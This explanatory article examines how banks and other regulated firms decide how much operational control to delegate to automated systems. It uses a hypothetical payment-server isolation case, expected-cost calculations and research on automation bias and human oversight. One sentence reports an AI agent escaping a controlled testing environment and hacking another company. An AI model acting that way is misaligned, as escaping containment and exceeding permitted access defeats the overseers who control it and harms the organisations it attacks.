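# Trust and delegation of operational control to automated systems in regulated industries

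## What delegating operational control means

Banks, airlines and power companies run much of their equipment through automatic systems, and must decide which actions those systems may take without a person's approval. Operational control is the power to change the state of a running system, for example by opening a valve, cancelling an order or disconnecting a computer. A firm delegates that power when it authorizes an automatic system to act within stated limits and can still revoke that authority. Engineers and psychologists studied such arrangements long before the current wave of AI, usually under the name "automation". *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines the term as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out.

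That definition includes a good deal of software that controls nothing. A program that scores loan applications or sorts security alarms by urgency only gives advice, and wrong advice has no effect until a person acts on it. A program has control if it can refuse the loan or cut off the server itself. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a program whose recommendations nobody ever rejects is close to having control.

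### A payment server at 3 a.m.

At 3 a.m., detection software at a hypothetical bank flags a server that processes payments. A program on the server has started reading files it does not normally read and is contacting an unfamiliar address. Either malware or a badly documented software update could explain this behavior.

The bank could have set the software to isolate the server immediately by cutting its network connections. Malware could not then spread from the server or send data out, but no payments could pass through it either, even if the server turned out to be healthy. Alternatively, the bank could have had the software alert its security operations centre, the team and tools that detect and respond to cyberattacks. Someone there would wake the on-call analyst, who would log in, read the evidence and decide whether to isolate the server, but any real malware would have more time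 to act in the meantime.

### Detecting, deciding, acting and recovering

The bank's response has several parts, so asking whether the whole response is "automated" is too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits such work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. On the payment server, the first two functions make up detection, and software does nearly all of it under either arrangement. Software probably carries out the isolation under either arrangement too, since the analyst only has to press a button. The arrangements differ in whether the analyst or the software decides to isolate the server.

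The three researchers described the degree of automation with a ten-level scale that one of them, Thomas Sheridan, had devised with William Verplank in the 1970s. The levels, applied to the payment server, are as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | On the payment server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The analyst works out a response unaided |
| 2 | Offers every option | A console lists all available responses |
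| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The list shrinks to isolating the server, blocking one account or watching |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The console recommends isolation and the analyst carries it out |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The analyst clicks "approve" and the software isolates the server |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Isolation follows in two minutes unless the analyst objects |
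| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The software isolates the server and pages the analyst |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | The analyst learns of the isolation by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if its own rules call for it | The analyst may or may not receive a message |
| 10 | Acts with no human part at all | The server goes offline and nobody has a say |

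Levels 1 to 4 are advice. At level 5 the software can act, but only with a person's approval. Delegation proper starts at level 6, where the software acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. The step from level 6 to level 7 seems small on paper, and at 3 a.m. there may be no difference, because an analyst who needs ten minutes to wake up and log in can't use a two-minute veto window.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation by first considering its effects on the people involved, including their workload, their grasp of the situation and their skills. Designers would then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They put the effects on people first because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an analyst who spends the night approving isolations is doing a different job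 from one who investigates them.

On this scale, more automation always means less human control, which isn't obviously true. An analyst with good tools for reversing the software's actions may have more control over the outcome than one who must approve each action in a hurry. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agreed with their colleague David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so the models' predictions may not match what people observe. The levels are still useful for stating who may do what, but they are a poor basis for forecasting how well people and machines will perform together.

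The four functions also end with the action, but much of the bank's work comes after it. Somebody has to find out whether the malware was real, remove it, check that no payment went missing or went out twice, and reconnect the server. Firms often automate this recovery less than the stop that made it necessary. Process plants, for example, may have automatic shutdown but manual start-up. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, sees a similar imbalance in AI tools for cyber defence. Its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, notes that few such tools yet exist for recovering from an incident. So even when software alone decides to disconnect a bank's server, the length of the outage can still depend on people.

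### What makes an industry regulated

A company that runs an online game can settle the same choice about a suspicious server in an afternoon, but a bank has regulatory obligations to consider. It operates under a licence that the authorities can restrict or withdraw. Its supervisor, an official body, can ask for proof that its controls work even before anything has gone wrong. The bank also has a duty to keep certain services running, and the FSB describes firms testing whether their critical operations can stay within an agreed "tolerance for disruption" in severe but plausible scenarios. Named people answer for failures. In the United Kingdom, for instance, senior bank managers need the regulators' approval and hold written statements of their responsibilities. Airlines and nuclear operators work under broadly similar conditions, with their own certificates and inspectors.

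These conditions do not all favor the same decision about the payment server. The duty to keep payments running is a reason not to isolate a healthy machine, but it is an equally strong reason not to let malware reach the other servers. An executive has to explain the outcome in either case, and blaming the software is not enough. The FSB holds that financial institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable even where machines do most of the active monitoring.

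### Containment actions and the safe state

Isolating the server is a containment action, one that limits harm by stopping, isolating or blocking part of a system. Other examples are tripping a reactor, halting trading in a share and blocking a suspicious card payment. Such an action may be less cautious than it looks if the system has no safe state, meaning a condition in which it can stay without causing harm.

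A nuclear reactor usually has a safe shutdown state. An automatic trip is a shutdown that starts without a human decision once measured conditions are met. It drives control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, at first roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power, so the plant needs cooling long after the trip. With cooling in place, the reactor can stay shut down indefinitely, and a false stop, which engineers call a spurious trip, leaves it no less safe than a justified one.

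An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state. The crew cannot switch it off at 10,000 metres and investigate the problem afterwards. They can shut down one engine or disconnect the autopilot, but the aircraft is still flying, and a person or another system then has more to do. The nearest thing to a safe state is on the ground, and getting there requires continuous control.

Stopping a payment system causes harm that is easy to overlook because nothing crashes or overheats. Wages do not arrive, card purchases fail, and a business waiting for money may miss a payment of its own. Customers may never notice a server that is offline for four minutes in the middle of the night, particularly if a second server takes over its work, but losing the same server at noon on payday is a serious failure. For a bank, a stopped system may be safe at first and become unsafe as the outage continues.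 Software with the authority to isolate a payment server therefore needs limits based on factors such as the hour, the number of servers already offline and whether a replacement is running.

### Forms of human oversight

The FSB consultation lists six common forms of human oversight of AI among its non-binding practices. Human-in-the-loop is the strictest about individual decisions because a person must approve every one, as when an employee signs off a health insurance claim. The FSB thinks this may suit situations where accuracy matters more than speed. Under human-on-the-loop, the system runs by itself and a person steps in periodically or when necessary, as with a chatbot that answers routine questions and alerts a human agent when it detects that a customer is frustrated. A system that wakes the bank's analyst to decide is human-in-the-loop, while one that isolates the server and pages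 the analyst, who can reconnect it, is human-on-the-loop.

AI-in-the-loop adds AI to oversight itself, for example software that monitors for problems and alerts people, who then respond. The FSB expects that firms may need this as their uses of AI multiply. Human-in-command applies to a system as a whole rather than to single decisions. People decide how much autonomy the system gets, set its guardrails and manage its overall effect. The FSB has in mind highly autonomous systems such as AI agents, which plan a series of actions towards a goal and carry them out with software tools. It gives no example of human-in-command, but a bank's executives would be exercising it if they ruled that security software may isolate staff laptops on its own and payment servers only with approval.

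A kill switch lets people halt or restrict the AI, as firms do when they disable algorithmic trading. The FSB also includes designs that return work to people in stages. Finally, contestability gives those affected a way to appeal, such as a customer who suspects bias in an AI-assisted loan refusal. Contestability does little for containment actions, because a customer whose payment failed overnight can complain and may get compensation, but the payment will still be late.

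A kill switch stops the security software but leaves the payment server running, whether or not it has malware. Isolation is a containment action that stops the server itself. A bank might well want both, along with a rule from its executives about which servers the software may touch. The FSB expects firms to combine forms of control.

None of them is effective just because it is in place. The FSB considers oversight meaningful when people have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is probably the easiest of the three to overlook. If the bank's managers blame analysts for isolating healthy servers but never for waiting too long, the analyst on call has a strong incentive to wait.

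Regulators are still debating how much to rely on human approval. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider it more important to retain overall accountability. The FSB's final guidance, published in October 2026, nonetheless describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The two positions are compatible because an executive can be accountable for a system whether or not it needs human approval to act.

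### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People often say that firms are slow to delegate because they do not trust the machine, which can refer to trust, reliance or trustworthiness. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the job to the system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on what it can actually do.

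Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Trust that exceeds that capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. A single overall level of trust is usually too coarse, though. The bank's detector may be excellent at recognising known malware and bad at telling an attack from a software update. An analyst with well-calibrated trust would rely on it for the first task and doubt it on the second, especially on nights when the bank installs updates. Lee and See call this specificity. A trusting disposition does not make someone careless. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while the others caught 18.7 per cent.

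Poor calibration leads to two kinds of error, which Parasuraman and Riley named in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not notice that the automated navigation system had failed, so the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without considering how it affects the people who work with it.

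Parasuraman and Riley (1997) found that disuse of automation commonly starts with false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose a payment server has real malware on one night in 10,000, and the detector raises an alarm on 99 per cent of infected nights and 1 per cent of clean ones. Over 10,000 nights, it will raise about one genuine alarm and about 100 false ones. Although the detector is very accurate by most standards, an analyst woken by it will find nothing wrong roughly 99 times in 100, and will sooner or later stop hurrying to respond.

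A system that is rarely needed is also harder to trust. According to Lee and See, trust in automation rests on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A system that stops a payment server in an emergency may go years without a real emergency, so the bank has little performance to judge it by and must rely on tests and on an understanding of how the software works. Software also mostly lacks the backing that human experts have. People trust engineers they don't know, Lee and See point out, because of the education and regulation behind the profession.

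Lee and See also expect trust to matter least in stable, hierarchical organisations that run on fixed procedures, a description that fits much of a bank. Procedure can make reliance entirely independent of trust. If the bank's policy bars software from isolating payment servers, the analyst will be called at 3 a.m. however much the analyst trusts the detector.

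## Theory: when automatic action pays, and why regulated firms hold back

A bank that bars software from isolating its payment servers assumes that waiting for an analyst will cost less than the software's mistakes. A rough calculation can test that assumption. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To use this criterion, a designer has to know how often the person and the machine would each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, what right and wrong decisions cost, and how common failures are.

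Software does the detection on the payment server whether or not an analyst is involved. The analyst adds a second opinion but takes time to give it, so the comparison also has to include the harm from delay.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Suppose the detector has just raised an alarm. The outcome depends on seven quantities. The values in the table are illustrative and do not come from any real bank.

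| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the alarm is real | 0.2 |
| L0 | Loss from a real attack if the software isolates the server immediately | $0.1m |
| Lt | Loss from a real attack that the analyst stops after a delay | $5m |
| Lmax | Loss from a real attack that nobody stops | $20m |
| C | Cost of a false stop | Varies |
| d | Chance that the analyst stops a real attack | 0.95 |
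| s | Chance that the analyst rejects a false alarm | 0.9 |

If the software acts immediately, the bank loses L0 when the attack is real and C when it isn't. The expected cost is p·L0 + (1−p)·C.

If the software waits for the analyst, a real attack usually costs Lt, but it costs Lmax if the analyst mistakenly lets it continue. A false alarm usually costs nothing, but it costs C if the analyst mistakenly isolates a healthy server. The expected cost of waiting is p[d·Lt + (1−d)·Lmax] + (1−p)(1−s)·C.

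Subtracting one from the other, and ignoring the cost of the analyst's time, automatic action is cheaper when

p[d·Lt + (1−d)·Lmax − L0] > (1−p)·s·C

The left side is the expected saving from stopping real attacks sooner and more reliably, and the right side is the expected cost of the false stops that the analyst would have prevented.

With the values in the table, a real attack costs an average of $5.75m under human review and $0.1m under immediate isolation. The difference is $5.65m, and a fifth of that is $1.13m. The right side is 0.72 times C, so automatic isolation is cheaper on average if a false stop costs less than about $1.57m. A false stop may well cost less than that at 3 a.m., with a second server ready to take over. At noon on payday it might cost $5m, and automatic isolation is then cheaper only if p exceeds about 0.44. A bank could therefore sensibly give the software this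 authority at night but not during the day.

The case for review depends heavily on s. An analyst who approves every isolation has an s of zero, so the right side vanishes and automatic action always has the lower expected cost, because the analyst only adds delay. An analyst may do this for good reason rather than out of laziness. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) includes a worked example of a control room where an alert indicates that a container is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is so reliable that the operator minimises expected cost by starting the cleaning even when they think the container is not empty. The paper's measure of responsibility reflects how far the operator's choice depends on anything besides the alert, and in this example it is zero.

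A reviewer is also less useful if the cases that fool the detector tend to fool the reviewer too. Ghanem (2026) modelled this problem in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* for software flaws and the tools that look for them. The chance that a flaw gets through is the product of the two error rates plus their covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. For the bank, this means measuring s on the alarms the detector actually raises. An analyst who correctly clears 90 per cent of all software updates may do much worse on the strange ones that look like malware. Ghanem also points out that people who read a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. A second AI model may be no better as a reviewer if its developers trained it on much the same data.

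Adding the cost of the analyst's time to the left side makes automatic action slightly more attractive. This hardly matters beside a $5m outage, but it matters a good deal for cheap actions that come in thousands, such as blocking a login. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar calculation for an AI agent, in which a firm chooses what share of the agent's actions to leave unreviewed. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, the firm should review everything. If the harm is smaller, the firm should leave some actions unreviewed, but perhaps not all, because later errors can build on uncaught earlier ones. In one example, where the harm is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

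A bank can also have the software wait a limited time for a person's decision before acting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) deals with software that asks a person for a decision and may not get a timely reply, a possibility that an earlier model by Horvitz did not cover. The best strategy then depends on the cost of waiting. If a false stop costs $2m and p is 0.2, isolating the server immediately has an expected cost of $1.62m, compared with $1.31m for waiting for the analyst. The software could instead wait five minutes and isolate the server only if the analyst hasn't answered. If the analyst answers in time in half of cases, and five minutes of a real attack cost $0.4m, the expected cost falls to about $1.06m. That figure assumes that the analyst reviews as well in five minutes as in an hour, which may be optimistic.

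### How often the alarm is real

All of these results depend on p, and 0.2 may be generous. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real from the frequency of attacks, the share of attacks that the detector catches (its sensitivity) and the share of harmless events that it flags (its false positive rate). Take a detector with 99 per cent sensitivity and 1 per cent false positives, facing one real attack per 1,000 events:

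p = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

About ten of every eleven alarms are false, so automatically isolating the payment server pays only if a false stop costs less than about $0.62m. Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would barely change this, but reducing false positives would. For 44 per cent of alarms to be real, as needed on payday, the detector would have to flag about 0.12 per cent of harmless events instead of 1 per cent.

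Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to computer security. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, only about two thirds of its alarms are genuine when it wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, and only about 2 per cent when it wrongly flags one in 1,000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the problem persists and that there is still no clear understanding of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

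A firm can raise p without buying a better detector by letting the software act only on the alarms it rates as most certain. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, using a language model to classify security alerts. When the model was at least 80 per cent confident that an alert was malicious, the system immediately isolated the affected person, device or service. The system closed alerts that the model classified as benign, and people reviewed the rest. It made 16 isolations a day, two of them wrongful, so p for the alerts that led to isolation was about 0.88. With the payment-server figures, a p that high would justify automatic isolation even if a false stop cost $40m.

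In the same simulation, automatic containment was faster than having people review every alert, with a median of 8.9 minutes against 28.7, and it cut reviews from 76 a day to 6. But it contained only 17 attacks, while human review contained 32. This was partly because the language model could also close alerts, and some of those it closed were real attacks that no person then saw. A bank could let the model isolate machines without letting it dismiss alerts. Canale concludes that automatic response suits a narrow set of high-confidence actions with limited potential for damage.

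### Reversibility, scope and speed

Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest p at which automatic action pays. This threshold is s·C / (D + s·C), where D is the expected saving on a real attack (the $5.65m above). The table below starts with the payday server and changes a few assumptions.

| Situation | Automatic action pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| A false stop costs $5m | 44% |
| Staff can reverse a false stop quickly, so it costs $0.5m | 7% |
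| A false stop costs $0.5m, but immediate action stops only part of the attack, so L0 is $2m | 11% |
| A false stop costs $5m, and a fast attack does all its damage before the analyst acts, so Lt is $20m | 18% |
| A false stop costs $5m, and a slow attack does little damage before the analyst acts, so Lt is $0.5m | 77% |

Reversibility matters a lot because the cost of a false stop depends on how long it lasts. An outage that costs $50,000 a minute reaches $5m after 100 minutes, but only $0.5m if somebody reconnects the server after ten. The bank could then accept automatic isolation from a detector whose alarms are real only 9 per cent of the time. Money spent on faster recovery can therefore do as much to justify automation as money spent on better detection. Reconnecting the server doesn't undo all the harm, though, because some payments will already be late.

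Narrowing the action also makes a mistake less harmful. The software might block the server's connection to one unfamiliar address and leave payments flowing. But malware may then keep spreading inside the bank, so the threshold rises again in the third row, to just above what the 9 per cent detector achieves.

Attack speed favors automatic action, because a faster attack can do more damage while a person reviews the alert. The UK outsourcing company Capita suffered a breach in March 2023 after an employee's device downloaded a malicious file. According to *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), an announcement by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, a high-priority alert came within ten minutes, but Capita did not quarantine the device for 58 hours. The law firm Alston & Bird recounts that the attacker gained access to a domain administrator account,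 which controls much of a network, within four hours. An analyst who responded within an hour might have been quick enough, so the breach is better evidence against leaving alerts unanswered than for removing people from the decision. If the attacker had needed four minutes instead of four hours, an on-call analyst would have had little chance of responding in time.

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) found a similar pattern when it examined when a robot should act on its own prediction and when it should defer. When errors did little harm relative to deferral, the best policy was to act on every prediction. When an error was 20 times as harmful as deferral, the robot did best to act only if its uncertainty score was below 0.236, where a threshold of 1.0 would accept every prediction. Both this method and the payment-server calculation rely on the user to estimate the harms. A bank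 can probably estimate the cost of an hour's outage from experience, but its figure for the worst possible attack will be closer to a guess.

Some guides to delegation leave out the harm that delay can cause. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, proposes a matrix based on a decision's consequences, how reversible it is and how well a firm can verify it independently. Human sign-off remains mandatory for consequential decisions that are hard to reverse, even when verification is strong. This seems reasonable for approving a large loan, where a day's wait does little harm, but it suits emergencies poorly because high stakes can be a reason to act before anyone is available to sign. Ghanem's criteria are similar but also include time-criticality and exposure to adversaries, both of which matter for the payment server.

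### Visible mistakes and invisible delays

A bank may decide against automation even when the calculation favours it. The FSB observed in its June consultation that banks are adopting AI more cautiously for core financial decisions than for operations and risk management, and attributed this to concerns about explainability and heightened risk. Some of that caution may reflect costs that the simple inequality omits, and some may arise because the manager who has to approve the change has different interests from the bank.

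A false stop has an obvious time and cause, and customers notice it. Harm from delay is harder to establish, because someone has to work out what would have happened if the bank had acted sooner. When the software stops a real attack immediately, the bank records a loss of $0.1m, but nobody sees the $5m or more that it avoided. If p is 9 per cent, a manager would also have to explain about ten false stops for every success.

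Suppose a false stop costs the bank $1m, but its manager expects criticism that makes the stop feel three times as bad. Automatic isolation is worthwhile for the bank if p exceeds about 14 per cent, but the manager will want p to exceed about 32 per cent. Between those figures, the manager will reject a change that would benefit the bank.

The premise that people notice wrong actions more than harmful delays is plausible, but it's an assumption, and the Capita case counts against it. The company's security tools had recorded the alert, so investigators could measure the delay to the hour, and Capita paid a £14m penalty, which shows that supervisors can punish inaction. But the breach affected more than six million people. Supervisors may never investigate a delay that makes a small attack somewhat worse, whereas even a minor false stop can produce complaints the same morning.

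Wrong actions by AI systems can attract attention far beyond the firm involved. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CNA lists this among the incidents that heightened policymakers' concerns before the FSB published its final guidance. The guidance tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Such a trigger could be a threshold for p or a limit on the cost of a false stop.

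### The protection of common practice

Managers also have reason to do what other banks do. If every bank requires human approval and an attack damages several of them, each manager can point to the others, and the loss looks like bad luck. A manager whose bank was the only one to let software isolate payment servers cannot make that comparison after a bad outage. Legal standards of care can reinforce this because they often depend partly on common practice. Each manager could therefore reject a system that all of them privately consider better.

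Delegation also changes who answers for a mistake. An analyst who isolates the wrong server answers for one decision, made with the evidence at hand, while an executive who authorises software to isolate servers answers for every decision it makes, in circumstances the executive could not foresee. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the threat of consequences influences human operators before they act, but an AI system has no career or professional standing to lose. Engineers can modify or switch off the system after a failure, but the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

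One reply is that nobody expects an autopilot to be accountable, and aviation holds organisations responsible instead. DeBardeleben partly accepts this, but insists that organisations must put preventive controls in place before the system acts, because otherwise they are held liable mainly after the damage is done. The argument supports tighter limits on actions that are hard to undo, but it doesn't show that a person must approve each one, particularly if waiting for approval is itself dangerous.

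Custom only partly explains slow adoption. It can explain why firms follow the same policy, but not why they settled on that one. Once most banks let software isolate servers, a bank that still waits for an analyst will have to defend an unusual policy. If this explanation is right, adoption should be slow at first and then fairly sudden, and the first managers to move should be those who are secure enough to survive a failure or have little to lose.

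### Paying for proof

A bank has to satisfy its supervisors as well as itself that an automated system is sound, and producing the evidence costs money. The FSB lists several difficulties with complex AI, including checking that a model is conceptually sound, confirming that it complies with the law, and validating it independently when the basis for its decisions is hard to understand. The trade body GFMA (2026), which represents large banks and other financial firms worldwide, told the FSB that inconsistent rules between jurisdictions add cost. It also complained that AI vendors often know far more about their systems than the banks using them, so a bank may lack the information it needs to show that it is meeting its obligations. Vendors' safety controls and audit logs are often proprietary, and a bank with several suppliers may have to build separate monitoring for each. GFMA has an interest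 in lighter regulation, but its point about vendors is hard to dismiss, because a bank has to be able to inspect a system to validate it.

The effect depends on how often the bank will use the authority. With p at 0.2 and a false stop costing $1m, automatic isolation saves an expected $0.41m per alarm. If testing, documentation and answering supervisors' questions cost $4m, the bank needs about ten alarms to recover the money. At two alarms a year, that takes five years. By then the bank may well have replaced the detector, which would mean testing again.

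Fraud detection offers many more opportunities to recover such costs. One large bank in the FSB's case studies uses an AI agent to propose fraud detection rules, and its analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect. The bank processes millions of payments a day, so a single review can cover many decisions. The agent helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and contributed to a fall of more than 20 per cent in fraud losses.

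A bank is right to count the cost of proof. But if supervisors demand evidence only about the machine, that cost unfairly favours the existing arrangement. Human reviewers also make errors, and the FSB lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among common misconceptions. GFMA asked that replacing an existing process with AI not automatically create a presumption of greater risk. A fair comparison would require a bank to measure d and s for its analysts as carefully as it measures false positives for its software.

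### The value of waiting

A cautious bank may also doubt its own estimates. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, showed that rejecting an innovation that looks good can maximise profit when evaluations are noisy and a randomly chosen innovation would be worse than the status quo. Suppose that proposals to automate containment typically lose a bank $1m a year, and a test of one product suggests a gain of $0.5m. If the test's errors vary as much as the products' true values, the best estimate is halfway between the two figures, a loss of $0.25m. The bank should adopt the product only if the test shows a gain of more than $1m. Rasmusen also expects more successful firms to require more favourable evaluations, and therefore to adopt fewer innovations.

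Waiting has another advantage if better information is coming. Suppose a system is equally likely to eventually gain the bank $6m or lose it $4m, and one year is enough to find out which. Adopting it permanently today has an expected value of $1m. If the bank waits a year and adopts the system only if it proves profitable, it gives up the first year's gain, say $1.5m, but avoids the possible loss. Waiting therefore has an expected value of $2.25m.

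That calculation assumes adoption is permanent, but delegation is revocable by definition. If the bank starts now and plans to withdraw the authority after a year if the system is bad, it still gains the full $6m in the good case and loses only the first year's cost, say $1m, in the bad one. The expected value is then $2.5m, slightly better than waiting. The advantage disappears if a single mistake in the first year could be catastrophic, or if the bank has dismissed the analysts it would need to take the work back.

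Waiting is also worth little unless the bank learns something in the meantime. It could run the software in shadow mode, recording what the software would have done without letting it act. This would reveal false stops fairly quickly, but much less about how the software performs in real attacks, because there may not be any. A second or third year of waiting might not help much.

Keeping the old arrangement may also become riskier over time. The FSB's final guidance, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), says that firms should recognise the risks of not adopting AI, including "diminished capacity to detect and manage cyber threats". As attacks get faster, Lt rises each year that a bank leaves its arrangement unchanged. Banks therefore have a reason to review the arrangement regularly, though not necessarily to buy the newest product. GFMA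 warned against prioritising complex, untested responses to extreme attacks over proven controls that still need improvement. A bank that patches its servers late could probably reduce its losses more cheaply by fixing that first.

### Why trading moved sooner

According to the FSB, systematic trading firms and large asset managers were early adopters of machine learning, and current uses of AI include high-frequency trading. Any theory that attributes slow delegation to general conservatism in regulated finance has to explain these cases.

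Comparing expected costs explains much of why firms automate trading. A trading opportunity may last only a fraction of a second, so waiting for a person would lose most of its value. A single bad order is usually small, and a firm can often sell what it has just bought at a modest loss. But losses can add up quickly across thousands of orders, which is one reason automated trading needs its own limits and halts.

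The incentives differ too. A trading firm sees its profits and losses every day, so a manager who automates can point to the gains as easily as critics can point to the mistakes. Frequent trades also spread the cost of testing and produce evidence quickly, so a firm learns more from a small trial than from waiting. Once some firms were trading faster than any person could, following common practice no longer protected slower firms from losing money to them. Even so, trading firms have not delegated control to every new technology. The FSB found little evidence of firms using generative AI, which produces text and other content, for fully autonomous trading.

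Containment software in a bank has few of these advantages, because real attacks are rare and its successes are losses that never happen.

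## Experiments on people who approve, veto or monitor automated decisions

In the payment-server calculation, the analyst performed well, with a 95 per cent chance of stopping a real attack and a 90 per cent chance of rejecting a false alarm. Those figures were illustrative, but the case for human approval depends on such rates. Psychologists and engineers have studied for more than forty years how well people do this kind of work.

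### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of an operator's job makes the rest harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who once ran the plant by hand but has only monitored it for years may be as clumsy as a beginner. The plant is also likely to be behaving abnormally when the operator has to take over.

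Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but an analyst woken at 3 a.m. has had no such preparation.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a firm installed a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, checking its decisions as it makes them is what Bainbridge called an "impossible task" for the operator.

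Automatic stops can still be the right choice. Bainbridge recommended automating shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response in any case. The difficult cases are processes that cannot simply stop, such as flight. Bainbridge also suspected that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training. A bank that automates isolation should therefore be wary of assuming it can cut its analysts' training budget.

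### Complacency and automation bias

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people monitor an automated system that sometimes fails. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions but missed some. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

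However, people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. They neglected the automation because they had other work to do, as an analyst does on a busy night, so boredom was probably not the main problem in these sessions.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem that the automation failed to flag even though other evidence shows it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors in an experiment that Skitka's NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes in detail. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

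The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid recommended the wrong response to six other events. Students followed these wrong recommendations an average of 3.92 times, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid. They put its accuracy at about 82 per cent, when it was actually 94 per cent, so doubting a system doesn't necessarily make people check it. Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. A bank might accept that trade-off for routine alerts but not for the rare attack that its detector misses.

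In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. People and machines together performed better in routine conditions as automation increased (an average rank correlation of 0.51), but people performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over (−0.34). This harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. On the payment server, that would mean going from software that describes suspicious behaviour to software that recommends isolation.

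### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People can follow machines too readily, but firms also struggle to get them to use good ones. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, paid participants a bonus for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would perform. Participants could rely on a statistical model or on a human forecaster, often themselves. Those who had watched the model work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers used the term "algorithm aversion" for this tendency to abandon an automated method after seeing it err.

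In 2018 the same researchers found that a little control made people much more willing to use a model. When participants had to accept its forecasts unchanged, about a third chose it. When they could adjust the forecasts within limits, about three quarters did. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference.

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from other people. Participants estimated quantities, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answers. The preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

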